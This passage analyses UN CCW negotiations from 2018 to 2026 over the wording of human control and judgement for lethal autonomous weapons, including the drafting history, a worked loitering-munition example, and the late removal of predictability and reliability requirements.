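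The American case ends by arguing that more manual control can make things worse. The 2018 paper gave the example of a system on American fighter aircraft that takes over when the plane is about to hit the ground and hands back control afterward. The pilot has less control for a few seconds but gets what they wanted. The same reasoning applies to munitions. A gunner has no influence over an unguided shell after firing it, but a homing missile keeps correcting its course. If a person had to approve each correction, the missile would miss its target more often and hit something else.

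In another paper that year, on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies, the delegation gave more examples. Software can show commanders where civilians are. Munitions can destroy or disable themselves if they find no target. Automatic defences against rockets give troops more time, so they need not fire back immediately at a suspected launch site.

The argument is convincing about steering but much less so about choosing targets, the function at issue in the Geneva talks. The collision system has a single goal that any pilot would share, and the homing missile follows a choice that a person has made. Selecting a target also raises the questions of whether the object is a lawful target and who is near it, and precision does not answer them. A Harpy will hit a radar antenna just as precisely when there is a school next door. The United States answers that international humanitarian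 law (IHL) binds people, not weapons, so the commander has to settle those questions before launch. The strength of that answer depends on what the commander can know at that point and how long it stays true.

### Whether "appropriate" has a minimum

Critics object mainly to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive recognises the value of human judgement, which the organisation considers essential for complying with IHL, but criticised the department for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 version. The Arms Control Association likewise noted that the department had again not clarified the phrase. Neither version sets a minimum level of judgement, so an official could decide that very little is appropriate for some weapon without contradicting the directive.

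The policy also covers only one department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the policy does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in American drone use abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

The United States replies that the law and the review process set the minimum. Commanders must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions whatever the weapon, and lawyers must examine each weapon against the law of war. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revised directive in 2023, told reporters that it left the approval requirements unchanged and that senior reviewers "are ultimately making the call", Breaking Defense reported.

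The legal half of this reply has some force. A commander who launches a weapon into a town with no idea who lives there breaks the duty of precautions, however the Pentagon defines "appropriate". But IHL sets no numerical limit on how long or over how large an area a weapon may operate, and lawyers can disagree about how much a commander must know. In 2011, for example, the British defence ministry concluded that an aircraft might lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors.

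The review is a weaker answer. It assigns people to make the decision but gives them no standard, since the three officials must verify that the design meets the disputed term itself, by allowing "appropriate levels" of judgement. The directive does not require anyone to publish the outcome, so outsiders cannot work out a minimum from past cases as lawyers do from court rulings. The officials never review weapons in the exempt groups.

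The requirements on time and area are the closest thing to a minimum in the directive, and critics of the phrase tend to undervalue them. A weapon that cannot stay within the limits its commander intended fails the standard, whatever level of judgement officials find appropriate. But the commander chooses those limits and the directive sets no maximum, so it does not prevent the gradual expansion that Article 36 had feared.

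### Who took up the phrase

Few governments seem to have adopted the American wording in full. Israel came closest in substance. It had called meaningful human control too vague, and its delegation told the early expert meetings that human judgement would be part of every phase of a weapon's life, from research and programming to testing, approval and the decision to use it. This idea is much broader than the Pentagon's. If judgement during programming is enough, every weapon meets the standard, because people program them all.

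The NATO allies adopted part of the US wording in their October 2021 principles on military AI, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in February 2020, contain the same phrase. Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, which had all spoken in favour of meaningful human control in Geneva, thus accepted American language within the alliance. This was a small concession, since the NATO sentence covers all military AI and leaves out "over the use of force".

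The United States dropped the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it sought wider support for its political declaration on military AI. The first draft, from February 2023, included the phrase, but the version that other governments endorsed from that November called only for "appropriate care".

The Cove gives Britain's current rule for military AI, set out in a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024, as "appropriate human oversight". It also quotes wider British doctrine as seeking "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", so a British document has used a term that British ministers had avoided. All these formulas use an adjective close to the American one but replace "judgement" with "care", "oversight" or "involvement".

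In the September 2026 text, the United States accepted "control" beside "judgement", in the merged wording that the Chair had been developing. According to IANS, the text treats both as necessary for complying with the law. IANS also relayed a *Washington Post* report that American and Russian diplomats had removed a provision under which people would review military targets identified by AI before an attack. For the United States, accepting both terms was consistent with removing the provision, because a mandatory check before every attack is a fixed level of human involvement, which the 2018 paper had argued against.

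Türkiye was more open, denying that the words created any new standard. The American argument implies much the same, because if existing law already determines how much judgement is appropriate, a text that requires appropriate judgement adds no duty. Supporters of a treaty could accept the word "judgement" and still reject that reading, as Human Rights Watch did in January 2026.

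## The search for a compromise wording on human control, 2018 to 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts at first avoided the dispute over "control" and "judgement" by requiring neither. In August 2018 it agreed on ten possible guiding principles. In 2019 it added an eleventh, on "human-machine interaction", a phrase from the title of a 2018 US working paper. Under this principle, human-machine interaction "should ensure" that any use of LAWS complies with international law, in particular IHL. The interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and how much is needed depends on factors such as the operational context and the characteristics of the system as a whole. Under another principle, people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine.

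The principle on human-machine interaction covers both a programmer who loads radar signals into a weapon's memory and a sailor who watches a screen with one hand near the off switch, and it does not assign either task to anyone. This made the principle easy to accept but left the disagreement unresolved.

The Group's work in 2020 and 2021 ended without agreed conclusions, and governments agreed on very little in 2022. In the conclusions of the 2022 United Nations report, they restated the existing duty of people who plan and conduct attacks to comply with IHL. The conclusions do not mention control or interaction.

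In 2023 the Group agreed that control over these weapons was necessary to uphold compliance with international law. It also said that states should, where necessary, limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and train the operators. India's delegate later called this the first time the Group had listed measures, according to the UN's transcript of the debate on 1 September 2026, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The 2023 wording was "control", without "human" in front of it. The American delegation used this as a precedent three years later, though it had looked like a drafting detail at the time.

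### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The Chair proposed his first rolling text at the second session of 2024. His drafts of 2024 and 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combined "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners preferred, while "context-appropriate" allowed the human role to vary with the weapon and the situation. In 2026 Sweden reminded the Group that this wording was already a compromise for many states, which had previously supported "meaningful human control" for years.

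The unusual adjective "context-appropriate" may well have come from Britain. The British government had used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" two years earlier, and British delegates defended the adjective in 2025. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the Chair replaced the British noun "involvement" with two stronger ones. The idea that the human role depends on context was older, since the Group had agreed to it in the 2019 principle on human-machine interaction.

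In May 2025 the Chair asked governments what the phrase allowed. Varella (2025) recorded his questions and their answers in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The Chair asked whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people might sometimes exercise control "in a more indirect manner, for instance before the system autonomously selects" a target. The answer determines whether weapons like the Harpy, whose crew makes its last decision at launch, can ever satisfy the phrase.

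Australia, Brazil, France and Germany replied that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France said people would control the weapon when they develop and program it, and again when they set its rules of engagement and limit its mission in time, space and objectives. It added that some situations would need more direct control, such as the ability to deactivate the weapon where feasible. The ICRC did not ask for physical control at all times either, but it wanted people to keep control over the weapon's effects.

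Human Rights Watch objected that the Chair had not made clear what "direct" and "indirect" meant. Its delegate argued that people should exercise control at the time of attack, not long before it, because proportionality depends on conditions that change quickly. The value of an off switch likewise depends on how much time the operator has to use it. Austria distinguished the kind of control from its timing, which the Chair had treated as one question. It said that indirect control differs in quality from direct control and does not have to come before the attack. For instance, a supervisor who can redraw a search area during a mission controls the weapon indirectly but in real time.

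Delegations also disagreed about what "judgement" and "control" meant. Britain described judgement as the ability to decide where, when and how to use a weapon, and control as the means of intervening and of limiting its effects. South Africa defined control more narrowly, as operating the weapon and engaging a target, and treated the decision to authorise its use as judgement. Under South Africa's definition, a commander who sets a weapon's search area and then loses contact with it has exercised judgement but hardly any control, whereas under Britain's, the boundaries of the search area are a form of control because they limit the weapon's effects.

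Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase altogether. The American delegation said that it was new and not required by IHL, and that a single standard built from several contested terms would mean something different to each state. Supporters of the phrase partly agreed. Australia accepted it as a compromise but denied that human control was a separate legal requirement, and Britain called control essential for complying with IHL but conceded that it was not a rule of IHL. Austria replied that states had created new rules for new weapons before, as in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and that doing so was their job.

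This dispute explains why the Chair moved the phrase in the draft he issued in December 2025. He had divided the rolling text into five numbered "boxes". According to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the Chair told observers in January 2026 that he had moved the phrase from Box II to Box III because Box II was for existing obligations under IHL and Box III was for obligations specific to LAWS. Opponents no longer had to accept a text that listed human control among the existing laws of war. Supporters could say that the Group was now proposing something new, which is a reason to negotiate a treaty.

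The move did not remove the ambiguity. In Box III of the GGE on LAWS's December draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), context-appropriate human judgement and control was still "needed to ensure" compliance with international law. If states need it in order to obey a law that already binds them, it is hard to call it wholly new. The draft then listed measures through which states "should" ensure it:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethical considerations;
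- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself;
- limit it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

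### Paragraph 36

At the March 2026 session, the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations rejected the American phrase as too weak to protect civilians. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several other states pressed for binding language requiring context-appropriate human judgement and control across a weapon's entire life.

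The Chair circulated a new rolling text on 5 June and built it into a draft final report on 7 July, according to the UN's transcript of the August opening. Paragraph 36 of the draft called for "human judgement and control", without "context-appropriate", and added that this did not imply constant direct human control. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the removal of wording about an "appropriate" level because it believes the level should always be sufficient and only the measures should vary. Cuba asked for "context-appropriate" to be restored.

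Four of the five measures survived in some form. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarised them as oversight by a chain of command, operational limits, human authorisation of changed parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The fifth, on the perimeter and military objects, was dropped. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked governments to restore a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. A tank will almost certainly still be a military objective when a weapon reaches it, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may by then be carrying schoolchildren.

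On 11 August the Chair circulated further suggestions. He reversed the nouns to "control and human judgement", because some delegations had complained that "human" directly before "control" was ambiguous. To make up for this, he added a sentence saying that human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly, provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use will comply with IHL. He avoided "must" and "should", and told delegations to treat the reversal and the new sentence as a package.

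In the debate of 1 September, governments treated the order as important. The United States welcomed the change, saying that the Group had never agreed on "human control" and that weapons had contained automated controls for decades. Portugal warned that someone could read the new order as permitting control without a human. Egypt, which attends without a vote, argued that judgement has to come first because people decide what the law allows, and control puts that decision into effect. It said that if control came first, a government might call a weapon compliant because of its technical safeguards alone. Germany preferred the old order but thought the content of the paragraphs mattered more.

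Ireland would accept the reversal in exchange for a stronger second half. Its proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, but required them to retain both the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects would comply with IHL and the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The Irish delegate did not want a single decision before activation to replace human judgement indefinitely. Brazil and Mexico liked the proposal, and France found parts of it promising. Germany supported most of it but asked to cut the quoted phrase, which could be read as requiring constant oversight. South Korea said it needed more time to understand retained capacity.

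The Chair had also deleted the limit on the number of engagements. Czechia defended the deletion, arguing that a system facing many incoming threats at once may have to fire repeatedly within seconds. This argument works for missile defence but is much weaker for a weapon that spends hours looking for vehicles. Ireland, Portugal, Mexico and Egypt wanted to keep the limit, while Germany and South Korea thought that limits on the scale of an operation already covered the point.

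The *Washington Post*'s report of a deleted provision on human review of targets is harder to match to the drafts. The closest wording, and probably the same provision, is in the measure on the chain of command. The December text says states should ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", especially of the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Italy described a similar requirement in the August version. On 1 September Russia asked the Chair to end the measure after the words "chain of command and control", which would have removed the human assessment.

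If so, the wording required less than the press account suggests. A person would have had to assess the legal consequences of letting the weapon find, choose and strike targets. Nobody would have had to approve each target, and a commander could have made the assessment for a whole search area before launch. A stricter government could have objected that nobody can assess the effects of a choice the software has not yet made, and demanded a check after that choice. Because the wording was deleted, the Group did not have to settle the question.

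The UN's transcript for 3 September shows that the Chair issued a revised draft that day and sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening. The public record therefore does not show who conceded what. When the Group adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), the agreed wording was "control and human judgement".

The scope of the requirement had narrowed too. On 1 September, the United States had asked for a reference to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict instead of international law generally. India and South Korea agreed, and Switzerland thought a version of the phrase, which comes from the CCW's preamble, could be a way forward. The Chair later described the result as a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on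 Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text covers only IHL and omits ethical considerations and references to design and development.

### One munition under each wording

Suppose a commander expects an enemy air-defence radar somewhere in a square of farmland five kilometres on each side. She launches a loitering munition that will spend up to 40 minutes searching the square for the signature of one type of radar, dive onto the first match, and destroy itself if it finds none. The square contains a village. The commander has a drone photograph taken just before launch, and she cannot contact the munition afterwards.

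A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 27 kilometres in 40 minutes, enough to cross the square five times. The commander therefore cannot know from the photograph who will be near the radar in the thirty-fifth minute.

The munition falls within the Group's characterisation of LAWS. According to the UN's transcript, the Chair recorded the understanding on 4 September that a weapon is not excluded just because it is limited to a category of targets, if the system itself decides what to attack within that category. If the commander had instead chosen one particular radar at a known site, the munition would probably fall outside the characterisation.

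The table assumes that the launch complies with IHL on the information available to the commander.

| Text | What it required | Of whom | Verdict on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "Human-machine interaction" that should ensure lawful use | Nobody named | Acceptable |
| Report, 2022 | Compliance with IHL | States, and people who plan and conduct attacks | Acceptable; IHL alone decides |
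| Report, 2023 | "Control", with limits on targets, time, area and scale | States, where necessary | Acceptable |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with five measures | States, which "should" ensure it | Doubtful because of the village |
| Draft report, July 2026 | "Human judgement and control", with four measures | A "responsible chain of command" | Doubtful without a way to deactivate the munition |
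| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | "Control and human judgement"; control may be indirect if people first find the attack lawful | "Human beings"; no state named | Acceptable |
| Irish proposal, September 2026 | Judgement, and the capacity to act on it throughout the operation | "Human beings" | Unacceptable |
| Final report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgement"; control may be indirect | People; states dispute what this adds to their duties | Acceptable |

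The commander satisfies the wordings of 2019 to 2023 because programmers chose the target signature and she set an area and a time limit. She would also have formally met the 2023 measures with a square ten times larger and a seven-hour search, because the Group set no maximum for either. Only her duties under IHL would have ruled out such an attack.

The December 2025 draft is the first under which the launch might be unacceptable. The munition's self-destruct mechanism is one of two ways to satisfy the draft's measure on deactivation. The village is a harder problem. In May 2025 Ireland suggested that weapons at sea might need less direct control than weapons near towns. A government that took this view could accept the munition over open water but demand a recall link over the village, while another might decide that 40 minutes was short enough in both places.

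If the stored signature also matches a civilian airport's radar, the launch conflicts with the December draft's restriction to military objects, even if the commander thinks such a radar is unlikely to be operating in the square. Once the restriction was removed, she could rely on her own estimate of that risk. IHL would still forbid her to aim at a civilian radar, but the drafts would no longer require her to avoid weapons that could mistake one for a target.

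The July draft's wording on the ability to deactivate a weapon is difficult to apply to munitions with timers. A timer arguably satisfies it, since it neutralises the munition without anyone's help. But a timer set before launch would not let a person stop an attack that has become unlawful, if that is the wording's purpose. India told the Group that deactivation in time may not always be possible, depending on the weapon's design.

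The Irish wording most clearly rules out this attack. When the bus stops beside the radar, the commander may know from another drone that the attack would now be disproportionate, but she cannot act on that knowledge. A recall link would let her do so until the enemy jammed it. Germany wanted to cut six words, and without them she would probably comply even with no link, because she had given effect to her judgement when she fixed the square and the time.

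For a munition with several warheads that could attack six radars in turn, the December and July drafts would have called for a limit on the number of engagements. After the Chair deleted that limit, a government could treat the limits on area and time as sufficient.

### How governments read the agreed words

On 1 September, Türkiye's delegate fully agreed that human control has practical value as policy but denied that it is a rule of customary law. Such a rule requires states to follow a practice consistently and believe that the law obliges them to do so, and she thought neither condition had yet been met. Three days later, Türkiye rejected any new legal standard and put on record that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

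She also addressed a clause on mission parameters, then numbered 36(d), which Türkiye read as allowing a weapon to protect itself and navigate on its own within parameters that a person had already authorised. She was concerned about jamming, since a weapon that has lost its link may have to change course without further approval. The clause may have been removed by the end of that evening. A week later France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among what was missing from the report, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

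Russia accepts the word "control" more readily than Türkiye does. At the preparatory meeting it called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. In May 2025 it had named some of those methods, including limits on targets, time and area, and testing in real operational conditions. On 1 September it objected to making a forecast of the weapon's effects a condition of control, and its delegate asked who would decide later whether the forecast had been correct. That is a fair question about any standard based on what a commander expected, but it is an odd reason to leave the forecast out, because military lawyers already have to answer it when they judge whether expected civilian harm was excessive.

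The two positions lead to the same result for the radar munition. Türkiye would apply the IHL obligations that bind the launching state and check nothing further. Russia would let the launching state decide that a programmed signature and a time limit amount to control, and other governments would have no agreed standard for disputing that decision.

Supporters of a stronger text stressed that humans must exercise control. Human Rights Watch wrote that the report affirms the need for "human control and judgment", although the agreed wording does not put "human" directly before "control". France told the preparatory meeting that the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, and Italy described that control as direct or indirect. This reading has good support, because the Chair's August package specified that human beings exercise the control, so software supervising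 other software would not be enough. Czechia, which did not want a new legal standard, had made much the same point on 1 September, saying that nobody may hand the legal assessment to another autonomous system.

The reading still does not settle when people must exercise control. A person who writes a target profile two years before a war is also exercising human control, and Czechia accepted testing and legal review as stages at which human judgement counts. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had warned in August that the talks' growing focus on legal compliance risked playing down the wider importance of meaningful human control. Panama later regretted that the adopted text had lost practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

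Austria's position shows how far supporters had to move. On 1 September its delegate said Austria could not accept wording that implied a one-off authorisation beforehand was enough. Three days later Austria joined the consensus on a text that allows indirect control. At the preparatory meeting it complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and it repeated that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons.

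## Predictability and reliability as requirements

Under the Chair's August 2026 wording, people could control a weapon indirectly if they determined, from the anticipated effects of an attack, that the attack would be lawful. This assumes that someone can anticipate those effects. Many governments wanted to require that the weapon itself be predictable and reliable and, in later drafts, traceable and explainable. These terms were still in the Chair's draft on the morning of 3 September 2026, but the report the Group adopted the next day contains none of them.

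### One failure in a thousand

Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs as intended, and engineers measure it as a failure rate under stated conditions. Predictability is how well the people responsible for a weapon can foresee what it will do and with what effects. A weapon can have either property without the other. Artillery shells that fail to explode one time in ten are unreliable, but a gunner who fires a hundred can expect about ten duds in the target area.

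The harder case is a weapon that does well in tests but is still unpredictable. In a hypothetical test, an army drives 1,000 vehicles past the sensor of a loitering munition that attacks military lorries. Ten of the vehicles are civilian lorries of a similar shape. The munition mistakes one of those ten for a target and makes no other errors, so its failure rate is 0.1 percent.

The army then sends the munition over a road out of a besieged town, where 60 percent of the vehicles are civilian lorries like the ten on the range, 10 percent are military lorries and the rest are cars. If the munition still mistakes one civilian lorry in ten for a military one, it misidentifies 6 percent of the vehicles it scans. That is sixty times the rate on the range, and only because the traffic is different, since the software is the same and nothing has malfunctioned. For every 100 vehicles that pass, it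 would pick out ten military lorries and six civilian ones. It attacks the first match, so the chance that it hits civilians is 6 in 16, or 37.5 percent.

Even 37.5 percent is a rough guess, because the error rate comes from only ten lorries among the army's thousand tests. One mistake in ten trials is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true error rate anywhere from 0.25 to 44.5 percent. The chance of hitting civilians on this road could therefore be as low as 1.5 percent or as high as 73 percent.

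Machine learning makes weapons harder to predict, because developers may not know which features their software relies on. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, gives the example of a system trained to recognise fighters with rifles. The system may have learned to look for a person holding something long and thin, so it could attack a civilian with an umbrella or crutches. Tests would not reveal this error unless they included people carrying such objects.

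A munition can also do what its designers intended and still have effects that nobody foresaw. Suppose the radar-hunting munition from the previous section finds and hits the right type of radar in 999 launches out of 1,000. During its 40-minute search, people wait six minutes for a bus beside the radar. If the strike is equally likely to come at any moment, there is a 15 percent chance that it comes while they are there, and the engineers would count that strike as a success. More testing would not lower that chance, but a shorter search or a link for calling off the attack might. Testing therefore deals mainly with a system's technical behaviour, while limits on time and area deal with its effects in a particular place.

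The CCW's amended Protocol II already sets numerical limits on reliability. No more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Governments could agree on such figures because a mine's timer works much the same way in any field. A reliability figure for target recognition would mean little unless it specified the place and the traffic there.

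### From a topic to a proposed ban

In 2014 and 2015 France preferred to discuss predictability rather than meaningful human control, which it doubted anyone could put into practice. From 2016 the ICRC listed predictability and reliability among the elements of human control, together with the ability to intervene, knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, and accountability. The same year Switzerland argued that it was hard to conceive of a weapon that would reliably comply with all of IHL without any human control over the use of force. In its 2019 report the Group listed predictability, reliability and explainability among characteristics that might need more clarification, but governments had accepted only the terms and no duty attached to them.

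UNIDIR's 2020 study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, by Arthur Holland Michel, distinguished how consistently a system performs technically from how well anyone can anticipate its particular actions. Holland Michel argued that every autonomous system is somewhat unpredictable in the field, even when it works properly, because its purpose is to handle situations that its operators cannot foresee. If he is right, a rule against all unpredictability would ban every autonomous weapon, so governments have to decide how much unpredictability to accept.

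In May 2021, the ICRC asked states to rule out weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This proposal made predictability a threshold, so a sufficiently unpredictable weapon would be unlawful however closely someone supervised it. If predictability were only one of several elements of human control, close supervision might make up for a lack of it.

### Whether the law already requires foresight

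The legal argument for such a rule is that an attacker cannot respect distinction, proportionality or precautions without a forecast of the attack's effects. The commander above the besieged road knows only that the chance of her munition hitting civilians is between 1.5 and 73 percent. An attack on an important convoy might be defensible at the low end of that range, but at the high end she would mostly be bombing refugees. She cannot weigh the harm against the military advantage, because she has no usable estimate of the harm.

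In a debate on 2 September 2026, opponents of a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit argued that existing law already deals with this. 한겨레21 reported that the Israeli delegation said IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack. In Israel's view, lawful use does not depend on foreseeing the weapon's effects, since unexpected things happen constantly on a battlefield. The United States objected that the provision repeated another paragraph, which allows states to use LAWS only in accordance with international law.

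These objections contradict each other. Israel thought the provision went further than the law, while the United States thought it added nothing. Austria agreed with the United States about the content but saw no reason to object. Its delegate said the provision fully reflected existing obligations and had been in the text for a long time without complaint.

Israel's point about available information is sound for ignorance about the battlefield. Nobody should condemn a commander for hitting a bus that no reasonable effort would have revealed. The point is weaker for ignorance about the weapon, because an army that fields a munition after testing it on ten civilian lorries could have tested it on a thousand. A commander may have acted reasonably on the information she had while her government acted unreasonably in giving her so little. Legal review is supposed to catch inadequate testing earlier,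 but the duty to conduct it comes from a treaty that several military powers have not joined. An explicit standard of predictability would have been useful mainly for those governments, though some of them objected to it.

### The line in the drafts

An earlier rolling text called on states to ensure that the effects of LAWS were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. The December 2025 draft left this out. At an online meeting with observers in January 2026, the Chair said he had streamlined Box III to avoid duplication and had added examples to Box IV of how states can ensure that LAWS are understood (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Acheson recorded no specific reason for dropping the four adjectives.

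Some participants complained that "previously agreed language" on predictability and reliability was missing. "Agreed" was too strong, since under the opening lines of the GGE on LAWS draft, nothing had reached consensus until everything had. Human Rights Watch asked the Chair to reinsert the line, arguing that meaningful human control requires both qualities.

He did so in the text of 5 June 2026, which became part of the draft final report of 7 July. The earlier line had applied the terms to effects. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the July draft applied them to the operation and functioning of LAWS, in particular the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Foreseeable effects were the subject of the ban that Israel and the United States opposed. The July draft thus had separate provisions for a system's behaviour and its consequences. The ICRC wanted both, and read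 them together as a practical version of the IHL prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also wanted to keep the requirement of testing in realistic and variable operational environments, which most directly addresses the difference between test conditions and conditions of use.

On 2 September, Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. Italy defended them as safeguards against unintended engagements, because people who understand how a system reaches its results can look for bias and correct it. According to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a machine transcript, Mexico also welcomed the terms and wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Delegations also disagreed over whether to qualify the terms with "adequately" or "sufficiently".

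A representative of the University of Nottingham answered the complaint about clarity the next day with definitions, noting that people in AI and robotics already use the words. 한겨레21 reported them:

- **Traceability** is recording, keeping and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- **Predictability** is reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.
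- **Explainability** is understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in those conditions.

These definitions are serviceable and make it hard to argue that the words have no meaning, but they do not set a required level of predictability or reliability. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan agreed that it was unattainable but replied that nobody was asking for it, and that a system still had to be predictable. The two delegations were closer than they sounded, since the July wording asked only for adequate predictability. But "adequately" is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate", so a government that distrusts how its rivals would interpret one has the same reason to distrust the other.

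### The closing session of September 2026

At the session's opening on 31 August, the Chair told delegations that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the United Nations transcript. On Thursday 3 September he circulated a revised draft. He acknowledged that some governments did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms under IHL, but said they mattered greatly to many others. He had kept the terms and added an explanation of what each required. He had also changed a related phrase because an understanding is "difficult to ensure". States would now ensure only that something "can be understood".

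The first reactions were positive. According to the United Nations transcript, South Korea was ready to accept the text in general, Canada could accept it, and France could live with it. Switzerland called it a possible landing zone but also the minimum, and warned that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole package. Armenia was pleased that the text still included safeguards on reliability.

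Russia and the United States were also friendly to the draft. The Russian delegate called it a step in the right direction that needed "fine-tuning", and said his delegation had not had time to study some new passages. The American delegate said the remaining work was mainly about how the text addressed the law, which he called "really a technical exercise". He said the Group had to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not one. The Chair, a lawyer himself, agreed that they had to get it right, then added in French that they should not be overzealous.

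Much of what followed is not on the public record. The Chair had reserved the paragraphs on human control for an informal meeting that evening and planned to take most of the others, including paragraph 39, in the afternoon. UNODA (2026) lists no formal session for Friday morning. On Friday, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that resistance from the US and Russia might still prevent an agreement. The Group adopted its report that day.

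On 26 September, the *Washington Post* described the closed hours, citing three people familiar with the negotiations and documents it had seen. According to NV's summary of the story, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), American and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" for roughly 15 hours with the cameras off. Each country had about ten lawyers, nearly twice the presence of other delegations, and the changes came so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, adds that civil society observers had to leave, and that one source called the process "a death of a thousand cuts". 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for Xinhua, places the changes on the last day. The 15 hours probably ran from Thursday evening into Friday, when the formal meetings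 had a gap.

According to the *Post*, the two delegations removed the requirement that systems be "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethical considerations, and the provision on human review of targets, which probably required a person to assess the legal consequences of the weapon's choices. The *Post*'s sources were anonymous, and the State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer its questions. But 한겨레21 confirmed the deletions by comparing the June text with the final report, which does not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability.

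It is less certain who was responsible. India, Israel and Türkiye had all criticised the terms in open meetings, so the United States and Russia were not alone. The American objection that 한겨레21 reported from those meetings was to the ban on unforeseeable effects, not to the four adjectives.

Some of the lost provisions were dropped in public. The table lists when the main ones were removed, as far as the transcripts and 한겨레21's comparison indicate.

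| Provision in the draft of July 2026 | When it disappeared | Objection or reason given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of engagements | Chair's suggestions, 11 August | Missile defences may have to fire repeatedly within seconds (Czechia) |
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | Chair's draft, 3 September | "Shall" sounded like a treaty and "should" would weaken existing duties (Chair) |
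| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | After the draft of 3 September | Unclear terms (Russia, India, Israel); absolute predictability unrealistic (Türkiye) |
| No material change of targets or mission parameters without a person | After the draft of 3 September | A weapon that loses its link may have to change course (Türkiye) |
| Ban on use when effects cannot be anticipated and limited | By 4 September | Repetitive (United States); beyond what IHL requires (Israel) |
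| Review of systems after modification | By 4 September | Not enough time to agree (United States) |
| Ethical considerations | Closed session, according to the *Post* | None found |

Several hours before the closed evening meeting, the Chair himself removed the paragraph on manufacture, to the regret of Austria, Brazil and Belgium. The *Post*'s account of the last hours is therefore compatible with his having given up provisions since August to keep the sceptics in the talks.

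### "Can be understood"

The phrase about understanding, which the Chair had softened on Thursday, remained in the report in place of the four adjectives. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the preparatory meeting the following week that the report's measures for reducing risk rested on one condition, that how people use LAWS and what effects they expect from them in a given situation "can be understood".

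A requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects is much easier to meet than a requirement that the weapon itself be adequately predictable, because people can understand that a weapon's effects are very uncertain. An army attacking a besieged road from above could argue that it understands its munition well because it knows that the munition mistakes some civilian lorries for military ones, and that nobody can say how many. International humanitarian law would probably still forbid the launch. But critics would have to argue from the general duties of distinction and precaution, because no agreed text would rule out fielding a weapon with such a wide margin of error.

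The report has no obvious substitute for traceability either, although it includes measures on responsibility and accountability. The head of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who had watched the open meetings in Geneva, told 한겨레21 that it would now be harder to establish what went wrong after an accident.

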